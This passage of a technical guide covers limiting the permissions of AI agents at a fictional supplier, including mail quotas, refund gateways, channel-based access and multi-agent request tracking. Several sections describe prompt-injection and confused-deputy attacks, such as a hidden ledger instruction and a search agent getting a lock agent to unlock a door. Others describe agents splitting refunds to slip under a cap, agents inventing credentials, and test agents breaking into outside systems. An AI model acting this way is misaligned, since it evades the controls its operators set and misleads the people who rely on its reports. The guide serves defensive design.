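Rules for incoming mail can keep some hostile messages away from the model. Nylas can reject mail from a particular address or domain before storing it, or it can send the mail to the spam folder or move it elsewhere. Nylas adds a meeting invitation to the agent's calendar only if the organiser's address passes authentication.

Rules that restrict incoming mail suit the operations agent better than the support agent. Marlow & Pike can have the operations mailbox reject mail from everyone except approved suppliers, but new customers have to be able to reach support. Even a trusted customer may forward a message that contains a prompt injection, so these rules reduce the number of attacks but don't make the remaining mail safe.

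A daily quota limits how far a mistake can spread. One of Nylas's examples caps an agent at 200 messages a day, and its platform enforces the cap. Paid accounts have no daily limit by default, so the customer has to set one. An agent could still send all 200 messages in a few minutes, so Nylas also recommends an hourly limit, for example 50, in the customer's own software.

Nylas's sample code for that hourly limit has two weaknesses. It keeps the count in memory, so restarting the program resets the count to zero. It also creates a new identifier for every send request, including retries. Nylas uses these identifiers to recognise repeated requests, so a retry after a connection failure may send the customer the same email twice. A company that copies the code should store the count permanently and reuse the original identifier for each retry.

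The quota is also more secure if the mail service enforces it. If only the company's own software does, a thief who steals the agent's access token may be able to bypass the limit by contacting the mail service directly. With a limit of 200 emails on the mail service itself, a thief sending one email a second would have to stop after about three minutes.

A quota also protects the company's other mail. Email providers judge a domain partly by what it has sent before, so a burst of unwanted messages from the support agent could cause staff emails to land in spam folders. Nylas suggests using separate domains to keep their reputations apart, but says a new domain needs about four weeks of gradual sending to build a good reputation.

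### Holding drafts for approval

Permissions don't cover what an agent promises in an email, but holding the email as a draft lets a person read it before the customer does.

Exchange can enforce this by letting an agent write drafts but not send them. According to Microsoft, the role "Application Mail.ReadWrite" lets an application create, read, update and delete email, but not send it. But Marlow & Pike removed the ability to delete mail from its list of permissions, and this role restores it. An agent with this role could also change a draft after someone had approved it but before they sent it.

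A separate sending service, a small program with its own account and permission to send from the support mailbox, avoids both problems. The agent can only read that mailbox, and it submits each proposed reply to the service. The service checks the reply, holds it if necessary and sends exactly the text that a person approved. Because the agent's account can't send mail, a misled agent can't get around the service. But the mail log may list the service as the sender, so the service has to record which agent wrote each message.

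Approving every message would soon become tedious. If the agent writes 50 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer has to spend 100 minutes a day on them. The reviewer will probably start approving them without reading, a problem Fisher and Galluzzo warn about with access requests. If only ten replies need approval, the work takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer has more reason to pay attention to each one.

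Nylas recommends requiring approval the first time an agent writes to a domain. Marlow & Pike can use a similar rule for people who aren't yet customers, and hold any message that mentions money.

### The support agent's mail policy

Marlow & Pike expects about 50 customer messages a day. It can start with these limits and adjust them once it has a few weeks of real figures:

| Subject | Limit | What enforces it |
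|---|---|---|
| Reading | The support mailbox only, with mail older than 90 days moved to an archive | Exchange |
| Incoming size | 10 MB per message | Mail server |
| Password resets | Redirected to the head of customer service | Mail server |
| Recipients | One per message, at the address on the account of the customer who wrote | Sending service |
| Replies | One per incoming message and three per customer per day | Sending service |
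| Volume | 20 messages an hour and 100 a day | Sending service |
| Approval | Replies to unknown addresses, replies with attachments, and any mention of a refund, credit, discount or sum of money | Sending service |
| Label | "AI assistant" in the display name, and a footer with a phone number | Sending service |

The daily limit is twice the expected volume, which leaves room for a busy day after a failed delivery run. Under the hourly limit, a misled agent would need at least four hours to send all 100 messages, so staff would have time to notice the first complaints. If the company's mail provider offers its own quota, Marlow & Pike should set that to 100 as well, in case someone steals the sending service's credentials.

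The recipient and reply limits would have prevented a mass mailing like Ash's, because the agent can't start a conversation or write to its whole contact list. It can still answer someone who isn't yet a customer, but a member of staff must approve the reply first. Staff must also approve replies to existing customers who write from a personal address, and the reviewer should check who the person is before releasing any order details.

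The size limit is less effective. Ten messages of 10 MB each stopped the mail server in *Agents of Chaos*, and this policy would accept all ten. A much lower limit would block customers' photographs of broken goods, so Marlow & Pike also needs enough storage and an alert when the mailbox is nearly full.

The approval rule will also miss some promises. It would hold "we'll refund your £40", but not "you won't have to pay for the broken ones". The prompt therefore still needs an instruction not to promise money in any form, and the head of customer service should read a few of the automatically sent replies each week to find phrases the rule missed.

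## Making the platform enforce the limits

Marlow & Pike's accounts staff spend part of every week paying small refunds, and the company now wants the billing agent to do this instead. None of the agent's five permissions covers refunds, so it needs a sixth. With it, the agent could send money out of the company if someone misled it, so this permission needs tighter limits than the others.

Suppose the company owes $180 to the restaurant owner whose glass racks arrived cracked. The support agent has filed her refund request, and the billing agent's model produces a call to the refund tool. Software can check the refund in five places: the list of tools the model sees, the tool gateway, the credential, the payment system's own permissions, and the network.

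### The list of tools

Before the model can call a tool, the agent's software requests a list of available tools from the gateway. Uppala's gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The gateway reads the role in the agent's access token and returns only the tools that role may use. The billing agent's list would include the refund tool, but not the tool that pays suppliers.

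A filtered list hides tools the model shouldn't use, but it can't control how the model uses the remaining ones, because the list is filtered before the model chooses an amount or a customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gateway that also filters the list. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway lists a tool if it would allow a call to that tool in at least some circumstances. The refund tool therefore appears whether the model is about to refund $180 or $18,000.

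Hiding a tool doesn't disable it. An agent can still call a hidden tool if a hostile email contains its name or the model guesses it. Someone who steals the agent's token can call the tool without requesting the list. If an administrator withdraws a permission at noon, an agent that fetched its list at nine may still have the tool on it. Uppala's gateway therefore also checks the role on every call.

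Filtering the list adds little delay. In a test of 1,000 requests on one machine, Uppala measured a median delay of 1.523 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. Looking up tools in a database took about nine-tenths of the median time. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds at most about 0.3%. But the test had no real network between the parts, and it timed the listing of tools, not the second check.

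### The gateway at call time

Once the model has written a tool call, the gateway can check its details. In AWS's example of a $450 refund, its gateway takes the account from the token, the action from the tool's name, and the order number and amount from the call, then compares them with the company's rules.

The company can't trust all these facts equally. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model can't alter what is in the token, but it writes the amount itself. Ji and Wu avoid rules based on details the model writes, because an attacker who misleads the model can choose those details.

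Their objection is weaker for the amount than for the customer. If an attacker gets the model to write $180 instead of $1,800, the payment system pays only $180, so a cap on the amount still works. But the model could put the restaurant owner's customer number beside a payment the Harbour Hotel made. A rule that checked only the customer number would approve the refund, so the gateway has to look up who made the payment.

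The gateway must also send on exactly the request that it checked. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, recommends finalising every detail of the request before the gateway checks it. DPoP, which ties a token to the software that requested it, doesn't protect an amount stated in the request, because its signature covers the request's address but not its contents.

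### The credential and the payment system

If the billing agent's program had the payment system's key, a misled agent that could run code might contact the payment system directly and bypass the gateway's rules. Marlow & Pike therefore gives the key only to the gateway, and gives the agent a token that works only there. This blocks calls that bypass the gateway, but the gateway still attaches a valid key to any bad call its rules allow.

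The payment key needs its own limits. Stripe, a payment company, warns that a stolen key may let the thief issue refunds and change where payouts go. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes keys for which an administrator sets access to each type of resource to "None", "Read" or "Write". The organisation can create a key that can issue refunds but has no access to payouts. According to Stripe's *API keys*, the organisation can also tag the key as belonging to an autonomous agent.

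The payment system enforces these settings even if the gateway has a bug. Stripe's *Why does my API key have limited access?* describes a limited key that returns an error when used to make a transfer or add an external account. But a key with permission to write refunds can issue one for $18,000 as well as one for $180, so the company still needs the gateway's cap on refund amounts.

The payment system may also have records that the gateway lacks. For example, it can normally refuse to refund more than the customer paid. *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, by Krishnaprasad at the business software company Salesforce, describes a similar arrangement for data. The platform checks each request in a layer below the agent, so the agent gets only the data it is allowed to see, however it words the request. This is Salesforce's account of its own product, and it includes no test results.

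### The network

Network rules limit which computers the agent's software can connect to. Marlow & Pike can allow connections only to the gateway and the company that supplies the model. If the agent's software can run programs, a hostile message might lead it to upload customer details to a stranger's website. That upload wouldn't pass through the gateway, so the network rules would have to block it. But network rules usually can't be based on the contents of an encrypted connection, so they can't allow a $180 refund and block an $18,000 one.

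Silverlock recommends checking both tool calls and network connections because the two checks fail in different ways. A request that exploits a bug in the tool software still has to satisfy the network rules, and a mistake in the network rules doesn't give the agent another tool.

His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. Someone has hidden an instruction in a ledger entry, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The agent tries, but the tool software rejects the call because the system withdrew the agent's access to the support service before letting the model read the confidential report. The network also blocks a direct connection.

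Silverlock calls this a "Trust Ratchet" because reading protected data can only reduce what the agent may do for the rest of the task. The example explains the design but includes no measurements of how well it works. Cloudflare sells network controls of this kind.

The table shows which check would stop each of several errors at Marlow & Pike.

| What goes wrong | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The model considers using the supplier payment tool | The tool list |
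| The model calls that tool anyway | The gateway |
| The model asks to refund $1,800 instead of $180 | The gateway |
| The agent's program contacts the payment system directly | The missing payment key, and the network |
| A gateway bug lets through a transfer to a new bank account | The payment system's permissions |
| The agent's program uploads customer details to a website | The network |
| The agent refunds $180 for racks that the company has already replaced | None of them |

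### A policy for the refund

Marlow & Pike can write its refund policy in ordinary English before anyone turns it into code. Allow a refund only if all of these are true:

- **Role:** the account making the call has the billing role.
- **Action:** the call is to the refund tool.
- **Amount:** the refund is more than $0 and no more than $200.
- **Customer:** the original payment belongs to the customer named in an open refund request.
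- **Daily total:** today's refunds, including this one, come to no more than $600.

The gateway refuses any refund that fails a condition. The amount needs a lower limit because a $200 maximum alone would also allow a refund of minus $500, which some payment software might treat as a charge. The rule also has to check the currency, since a program that reads only the number would treat £200 the same as $200.

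AWS's gateway enforces rules written in a language called Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), staff can describe a rule in ordinary language and have software convert it to Cedar. The gateway refuses any action that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it.

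The daily total is the hardest limit to enforce because Cedar excludes operations that keep a running record. AWS also offers "temporal" policies, which group calls into sessions, but the software making the calls has to supply the session's identifier. A session may not last exactly a day, and a new identifier may not preserve the old total.

A small service with its own database can keep the running total instead, but it has to reserve the amount of each refund before the payment system pays it. Otherwise, if the company has already refunded $400 and two $180 refund requests arrive together, the service could calculate a total of $580 for each and approve both, bringing the real total to $760.

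The company can then test the policy with three requests. Each comes from the billing role and asks for $180.

| Original payment | Open refund request | Already refunded today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant owner's | Restaurant owner's | $150 | Allowed, for a total of $330 |
| Harbour Hotel's | Restaurant owner's | $150 | Refused, because the customers don't match |
| Restaurant owner's | Restaurant owner's | $450 | Refused, because the total would be $630 |

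An amount cap alone would have allowed all three. The company needs similar tests for the other conditions, including tests with refunds of exactly $200 and $200.01.

The tester should send these calls straight to the gateway. If the tester asks the agent for a forbidden refund and the model declines, no call reaches the gateway and the rule goes untested. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the rule allows refunds below $1,000, and the tester sends direct calls for $500, which the gateway should allow, and $2,000, which it should refuse.

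The allowed request matters as much as the refused ones. If someone mistypes the tool's name in the rule, a gateway that refuses by default will block every request and still pass both refusal tests. The tester should also check the payment system's records to confirm that only the allowed refund went out.

### AC4A: permissions on the data

The refund policy controls one tool, but an agent can sometimes reach the same data in several ways, such as through a calendar tool or the calendar's web page. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data itself, so the same limit applies to both routes.

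In AC4A, the developer of an application arranges its data in a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, then months, then days. A permission allows one action, such as reading, on one branch, such as June 2026, and everything below it. When an agent calls a tool, the developer's code works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A refuses the call unless the permissions granted by the user cover all of them.

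When an agent uses a web browser, AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent sees it. An agent with permission only to read the calendar for June 2026 can see that month, but not the button for saving a new event.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a game of tic-tac-toe with a protected history, and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June couldn't read July or add an event in June. It couldn't book a flight until the user granted permission for that flight, and it then needed another permission to read the credit card.

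The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves. The demonstrations are good evidence that the mechanism can work with both kinds of agent, but they don't measure how often it fails under attack or blocks legitimate work.

AC4A has no simple way to cap the amount of Marlow & Pike's refund. Sharma and Grossman give almost the same example, a checkout below $200, and plan to add such conditions later. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later use that permission to delete another on the same date.

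The web version depends on labels that connect parts of a page to the data they contain. Any part without a label stays visible. If Outlook changed its page design, a label might stop matching and the agent could see something AC4A used to hide. Sharma and Grossman consider the system's biggest practical limitation to be the work of writing and maintaining these labels and the matching code for tools.

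AC4A's safety condition for the subtraction step is also too weak. It requires the developer's code never to return anything beyond what the call needed. Code that always returned an empty result would meet this condition, yet AC4A would then approve every call. Developers therefore also have to make sure the code never drops a permission the user hasn't granted.

### AgentGuard: rules on each tool call

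*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies attribute-based rules to tool calls instead. A rule can use the agent's identity, the tool, the call's details and target address, and the agent's earlier actions in the session. For example, Marlow & Pike could allow the billing agent to read invoices and email customers, but stop it from emailing an unfamiliar address after it has read an invoice.

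A developer adds about ten lines of code to the agent's program. This code sends each tool call to a central server, which allows it, denies it or holds it for a person to review. The server can also use a language model to judge the call. This may catch problems that no rule covers, but a hostile message might mislead that model too, so the company shouldn't treat its judgement as an enforced limit.

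The *AgentGuard* paper's evaluation is a table comparing the system's features with those of ten others, on criteria that AgentGuard's developers chose. The paper doesn't report any attack tests or measurements of delay. The comparison may help a company choose software, but it isn't evidence that AgentGuard stops more attacks than the others.

AgentGuard also depends on code inside the agent's program to carry out the server's decision. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, or the agent runs a separate program, a call might never reach the server. Marlow & Pike could use AgentGuard alongside its gateway but should still keep the payment key out of the agent's program.

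### When a person has to approve

The policy blocks every refund above $200, although some customers will be owed more. Marlow & Pike can add an exception so that the gateway holds refunds above $200 and up to $1,000 until the finance director approves them. The $600 daily total limits what the agent can pay without approval, so refunds that she approves don't count towards it.

If the company pays 40 refunds a month and only four exceed $200, the director can look up the order and the customer's photographs before approving each of those four.

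Asking her so rarely also guards against approving requests unread, a habit Fisher and Galluzzo's NIST post calls "consent fatigue". They compare it to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. Silverlock makes a similar point about Windows, which asked users to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention to the prompts. Both comparisons support keeping approvals rare, though neither source measures how people respond to agents.

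An approval request should show the customer, the payment and the amount as the gateway recorded them, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. Silverlock recommends that an approval cover one fixed action for a limited time and add nothing to the agent's general permissions. If the director approves an $800 refund, the agent shouldn't be able to use that approval to pay another $800 the next day.

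The company also has to decide what the agent does after a refusal. AC4A has four settings for this. The agent can ask the user for permission or look for another way to do the job. A model can propose the missing permission for the user to approve or, in a setting called "YOLO", grant it automatically. Sharma and Grossman say this last setting provides no security beyond a log of what happened.

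Looking for another way to complete a blocked action can also be risky. After the gateway holds a $300 refund, the agent might try two refunds of $150, each below the cap. Marlow & Pike can prevent this by having the gateway close a refund request as soon as it pays any part of the refund. The second refund then has no open request to match.

### How enforced limits fail

A refund can satisfy every condition in the policy and still be a mistake. If the support agent requests a refund for racks that arrived intact, the billing agent can send $180 to the right customer, within both limits. Sharma and Grossman say that AC4A can likewise keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that it takes the correct action.

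A rule can also allow more than its author intended. In one of AWS's examples, a rule blocks discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator then adds a condition so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but a customer who orders 73 limited-edition items can now get the discount.

AWS's analysis software detects that this change allows more requests. It can also find rules that allow everything or contradict themselves, but it can't check whether a rule matches what the company intended. In AWS's own guide to Cedar, for example, the stated requirement is a refund of "$500 or less", while the rule allows only refunds below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. A rule that allowed too much would cost the company money. The tests should therefore include amounts at the limit.

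A platform's rules may not cover every request. AWS's gateway applies its policies only to MCP tools and always allows MCP "resources", another way of supplying data to a model. If an administrator connected customers' invoices as a resource, those policies wouldn't restrict who could read them.

A correct rule blocks nothing while enforcement is off. AWS's gateway has a "LOG_ONLY" mode that records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. In Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a $2,000 refund that broke the rule went through in this mode. The mode is useful for testing a new rule, but someone has to remember to turn enforcement on afterwards. AWS's refund tutorial also leaves out the login check for simplicity, so a company that copied the setup unchanged would accept calls from anyone who could reach the gateway.

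AI companies have also had trouble containing agents. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' real systems. In Anthropic's case, this happened during misconfigured tests.

The gateway also relies on other systems being secure. Uppala's design doesn't protect against someone who steals the key that signs access tokens, or who plants malicious tool descriptions in the gateway's database. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. So before turning on refunds, Marlow & Pike should cancel any old payment keys that staff or contractors have left in settings files.

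The gateway also needs a rule for when a check stops working. If the service that counts the daily total goes down, the gateway should refuse refunds until the service returns rather than pay them without the limit. The restaurant owner may have to wait until the next day for her $180, but a member of staff can pay her manually if she can't wait.

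## Handling requests from people and agents with different access

Marlow & Pike's gateway checks that a refund call comes from the billing agent's account, but it doesn't check who asked the billing agent for the refund. The request could have come from the finance director, but it could also have come from a warehouse picker or the support agent, neither of whom is allowed to issue refunds.

The same gap exists for reading. The warning from Microsoft about agents that answer anyone from everything they can access applies here too, but how much a person gains depends on what they could already do:

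extra access = (agent's permissions) − (requester's permissions)

Adding refunds gives the billing agent six permissions. A picker who has none of them could use all six through the agent, while a finance director who already has them gains no extra access.

Microsoft evaluates sensitivity labels and information barriers (rules that restrict communication between certain groups of staff) when an agent opens or shares content. But it doesn't control how another company's agent behaves while it runs, so whoever builds the agent has to decide whether the person asking gets an answer. The builder can tie the agent's access to a shared space and control who enters that space, or check the permissions of each person who asks.

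### Access that belongs to the channel

Claude Tag, a public beta from Anthropic, lets staff give the company's Claude model a task by tagging it in a Slack channel. The agent has the same access whoever in the channel tags it.

In *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Noah Zweben of Anthropic's Claude Code team rejects delegated access because Claude may work when nobody is signed in, and several people may give it instructions at once.

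Claude has its own account in each system. An administrator sets default connections for the workspace, which every channel inherits, and then changes them for particular channels. For example, Claude might be able to read a database from a general channel but edit it only from the data team's private channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity shared across the workspace's public channels.

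Anthropic's *Agent identity*, the product's technical documentation, describes what happens to a request:

1. An employee tags Claude, and the task gets its own session in a thread under the message.
2. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that thread, which holds none of the company's stored credentials.
3. When Claude needs something from outside, the request goes to Agent Proxy, a checkpoint at the edge of the sandbox. It blocks any destination that the settings don't allow.
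4. Agent Proxy takes the right credential from a separate store and attaches it to the request, so the model never receives the key.
5. Claude posts the result in the thread under its own name.

Marlow & Pike's gateway protects its payment key in the same way. According to the documentation, a new Agent Proxy setup can already reach a list of software download and developer sites, although Zweben writes that it blocks every destination an administrator hasn't allowed. Claude's web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside the proxy's rules. An administrator who wants to block all unapproved traffic has to choose a stricter setting and also account for these searches.

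In a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses the employee's own Claude account and connections, and most of its work appears under her name. In a group message, it goes back to using its service accounts. The head of accounts could therefore ask the same question in both places and get different answers.

A channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings include that repository. Anthropic openly acknowledges how far this departs from access lists for individual users. Zweben calls it "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams.

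The drawback is that joining a channel now gives a person access to data. Suppose Marlow & Pike connected its accounts channel to customers' invoices, and the warehouse manager joined for an afternoon to follow a delivery dispute. He could ask Claude what every customer owes, and keep asking until someone removed him. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that people join channels for visibility or convenience and that organisations rarely map who can use the agent. It advises them to treat channel membership as granting access.

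Administrators can avoid the gap by setting a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member:

channel's access ⊆ (permissions of member 1) ∩ (permissions of member 2) ∩ … ∩ (permissions of member *n*)

Nobody then gains access to anything new by asking Claude, but each new member may reduce what it can do for everyone else. Zweben mentions this option but reports that the teams getting the most from Claude give it generous access at the start and cut back later. A company that does the same will have the gap from the first day. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator can choose which members may call on Claude. That would stop the warehouse manager from asking Claude about debts, but he could still read its answers to his colleagues' questions.

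Channels aren't completely separate either. Claude keeps a memory for each one, but Anthropic says Claude can also save notes from a public channel and read them in every channel of the workspace. A false statement posted in a public channel might therefore affect Claude's work in the accounts channel.

Zweben claims that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents", because Claude uses nobody's personal credentials there. The documentation now describes an exception. If a member agrees, Claude can use her own connections for a task she gives it in a channel. Other people's requests in that thread still run with the channel's access, which is a sensible limit. But Anthropic says only that Claude is "designed to" treat their messages as information rather than instructions, so this protection seems to depend on the model.

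In return, the company can easily switch the agent off, since removing its identity ends its access everywhere. The connected systems also log Claude's actions under a service account, although an investigator may have to check the Slack thread to learn who requested them.

### Access limited by who is asking

The alternative is to let the agent do only what both it and the requester may do. Delegated access uses the same overlap, but here the agent keeps its own account and the requester's permissions are an extra check. The billing agent would then refuse the picker's requests and still carry out the finance director's.

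Anthropic plans to add such a check, called an "identity-aware overlay", to Claude Tag. Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. Anthropic also plans one-off approvals for sensitive actions. The Cloud Security Alliance described the overlay as announced but not shipped, and it apparently still hasn't shipped. In early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation didn't mention it and stated that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

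Applying the overlap takes more work than it may seem. Software has to match a name in a chat to the same person's account in every connected system. No one requests the nightly payment reminders, so the company needs a separate rule for scheduled work. Customers have no accounts in Marlow & Pike's systems, so their overlap is empty, and a support agent that applied it literally couldn't tell a customer where her order was. The company has to write down what a customer may do, such as read her own orders and open a return on them.

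It also blocks some answers that people should get. A job applicant isn't allowed to open a manager's calendar, but the recruiting agent has to be able to tell her that the manager is free on Thursday at two.

If the finance director asks in a group chat with eight members what the Harbour Hotel owes, the permission check passes because she is allowed to see the figure, but seven other people then read it too. The software has to check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer, or reply to her privately.

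For Marlow & Pike, channel access is enough for stock levels, which any member of staff may know. For invoices and applications, the company should check the requester and send the answer in a direct message.

### How the support agent can cause a refund

Marlow & Pike took refund permission away from its support agent but let it file refund requests with accounts. That was reasonably safe while a clerk read the requests. Now that the billing agent handles them, a dishonest customer can get money in four steps:

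1. She emails support to report that her glasses arrived broken, although they didn't, and asks for $180.
2. The support agent files a refund request.
3. The billing agent reads the request, which came from another of the company's agents, and calls the refund tool.
4. The refund meets every condition in the gateway's policy, including an open request in her name, so the gateway allows it.

The open request was supposed to tie each refund to a real complaint, but the support agent wrote it based only on what the customer said. An agent with no refund permission can therefore cause refunds of up to $200 each and $600 a day.

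An agent can use its own permissions and, indirectly, those of every agent that acts on its requests without checking them. The support and billing agents have six permissions each, so the support agent could use twelve if the billing agent didn't check its requests. If none of the four agents checked the others' requests, each could use all 21 permissions, and separate accounts would protect the company no better than one shared login.

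Ji and Wu demonstrated this kind of confused deputy attack on a front door's smart lock. In their test, a user installs a web search agent from an outside developer on a system that already has an agent for the lock. The search agent has no tool for unlocking anything, but its hidden prompt includes an instruction to ask the lock agent to open the door before each search. When it does, the lock agent unlocks the door. An instruction hidden in a web page can make a search agent without that prompt do the same. Ji and Wu got such attacks to work on three systems for running groups of agents, but these were proofs of concept and don't show how often an attempt would succeed.

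### Carrying the requester's identity along

When a refund request begins with a customer's email, software has to send that fact to the gateway in a signed token that the model can't edit. If the model reported the origin itself, it could be misled into writing "the finance director has approved this".

OAuth has a standard for this called Token Exchange. The support agent's software presents two tokens to the identity service, one for the person who asked and one for the agent. It gets back a new token for the billing service, with the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. The new token can carry fewer permissions than the original two.

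When the billing agent exchanges that token for another, the identity service can record the support agent as an earlier actor. This record helps investigators, but the standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. A payment system that follows the standard would base its decision on the customer and the billing agent, and ignore the support agent between them.

Transaction tokens, a related design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, can carry more of the history. When a request enters the company's systems, a token service issues a short-lived token that records who started the request, the request's identifier, and details such as the order number. Each service passes the token on, and its signature reveals any change. Marlow & Pike's mail software could request a token for each incoming email, with the customer's number and "support mailbox" as the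 origin.

A transaction token usually lasts for minutes, but a refund request may wait overnight. The company would then have to store the request's origin with it, in a record that neither agent can change, and issue a new token in the morning. The token also can't correct a mistake about who sent the request. If someone breaks into the customer's email account and sends the request from there, every service in the chain will still receive the customer's number.

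The company also can't limit each request to the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. The support agent has no refund permission, so this would block every refund request that passed through it. Knowing where a request began lets the gateway apply a stricter rule to those that started with a stranger's email.

### Following what a request depends on

A token identifies who started a request, but it doesn't record what the agents read while handling it. A clerk might ask the support agent an honest question and direct it to an email that contains a hidden instruction. SEAgent, the system Ji and Wu built, also tracks what the agents read.

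Administrators label each agent as trusted or "unfiltered", meaning unverified, and each tool by how sensitive its action is. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to it against a set of rules. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them. In the front door attack, the path ran from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocked the call.

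No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that tools return, or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Neither benchmark covers attacks that pass from one agent to another. Ji and Wu found no large benchmark for these, so the front door case is the evidence that SEAgent stops them.

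The SEAgent paper reports only two false alarms in its single-agent tests, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. Its tests with several agents left out the labels and rules and measured only running costs and completed tasks. We therefore don't know how often SEAgent would block honest requests between agents.

This could happen every day at Marlow & Pike. The support agent belongs to the company and would count as trusted, but customers' emails are unfiltered outside material. Another SEAgent rule stops such material from triggering sensitive actions. Most refunds begin with a customer's email, so the rule would block honest refunds as well as dishonest ones. The company could have SEAgent ask a clerk instead, but one option it offers is to always allow the same pattern, and a busy clerk who chose it would permanently reopen the leak.

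*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, first called PCAS and later renamed FORGE, whose rules can also require approval. It too keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and before each action it collects everything the action depends on. It takes the user's identity from a verified credential, not from anything an agent writes, and a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it.

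When several agents work at once, a chronological log can't reliably show which approval applies to which action. Suppose the head of accounts approves the restaurant owner's refund at 10:02, and at 10:03 the billing agent tries to refund the Harbour Hotel. The log shows only that an approval came before an attempted refund. The graph has no link between the two, so PCAS can refuse the hotel's refund.

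The researchers tested approvals on MALADE, which several of them had helped to build. It is a group of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before it opened drug label data from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the user behind the request needed the right role. Without enforcement, the agents opened the data without approval 40 times in 15 trials. With PCAS, they never opened it without approval, and all 15 trials still produced the correct answer. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, because the blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again. This is good evidence that software can make agents ask for approval first, but it doesn't show how well a supervisor would spot a bad request.

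On AgentDojo, PCAS cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a much simpler defence, in which a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent may use, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of tasks. A company whose agents can't do much damage might reasonably prefer the simpler defence.

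For customer service, the paper's first version reported that compliance with company policy rose from 48% to 93% with PCAS. The later version reports the share of tasks the agents completed successfully, which rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. When PCAS blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake and continue.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested a problem similar to the recruiting agent's calendar problem. They gave a man called Alex four agents, for his private life, his manager, his project team and a client, and allowed questions along only four of the twelve possible routes between them. When the manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, the private agent's draft answer mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. A second model, which checked whether the answer gave reasons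 as well as times, rejected it. The next draft listed only when he was free or busy.

Software enforces the four routes, but the check on wording depends on a model, and the researchers acknowledge that a cleverly worded answer could get past it. A list of routes can also allow indirect access. The client's agent can't question the private agent directly, but it can question the project agent, which can question the private agent. In the calendar example, the model that wrote the answer had no tools and so couldn't pass a question on. Marlow & Pike could do without the check on wording by giving its recruiting agent a calendar tool that returns only free times.

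### A request that the gateway can check

Marlow & Pike can also stop relying on the support agent's account of what happened. The agent fills in a form with a customer number, an order number, the damaged items and an amount. The form has no free-text field where the agent could pass along an instruction. The gateway then checks each claim against a record that the support agent can't change.

| Claim | Record to check | Who can change the record |
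|---|---|---|
| The customer paid for this order | Payment system | Neither agent |
| The goods came back | Scan at the warehouse door | Warehouse staff |
| The company hasn't already replaced them | Dispatch log | Warehouse staff |
| The amount is right | Prices on the original order | Sales staff |

The choice of record matters because the agents can write to some records themselves. The support agent can open a return and add notes to a customer's file, so neither a return nor a note proves that the customer sent anything back. The billing agent can create invoices, so the gateway should take the price from the order rather than the invoice. Broken glass is often not worth posting back, and in those cases a clerk has to look at the photographs.

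These checks also catch facts that an agent has made up without anyone misleading it. Evan Ratliff, a journalist, founded a start-up called HurumoAI. He told Scientific American that every co-founder and employee except him was an AI agent. According to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025), the agents designed a logo, built a website and eventually released a product. Ratliff also wrote about them for Wired in *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*.

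One of them, Kyle, invented a Stanford degree and an investment of at least a million dollars. R&D World reports that agents stored their inventions in memory and later recalled them as true. Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made up". If each of the four claims in the table independently had a 10% chance of being made up, about 34% of refund requests would contain at least one invention. His figure is a rough impression of one company's agents, but even a much lower rate would justify looking up the facts.

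### A cap by origin

Some false claims will still match the records. A customer could return a box of glasses that she broke herself. The gateway can limit the loss by applying lower limits to refunds that began with a customer's email:

| Where the request began | Largest refund without a person | Daily total without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | $200 | $600 |
| Customer's email | $50 | $150 |
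| Unknown | None | None |

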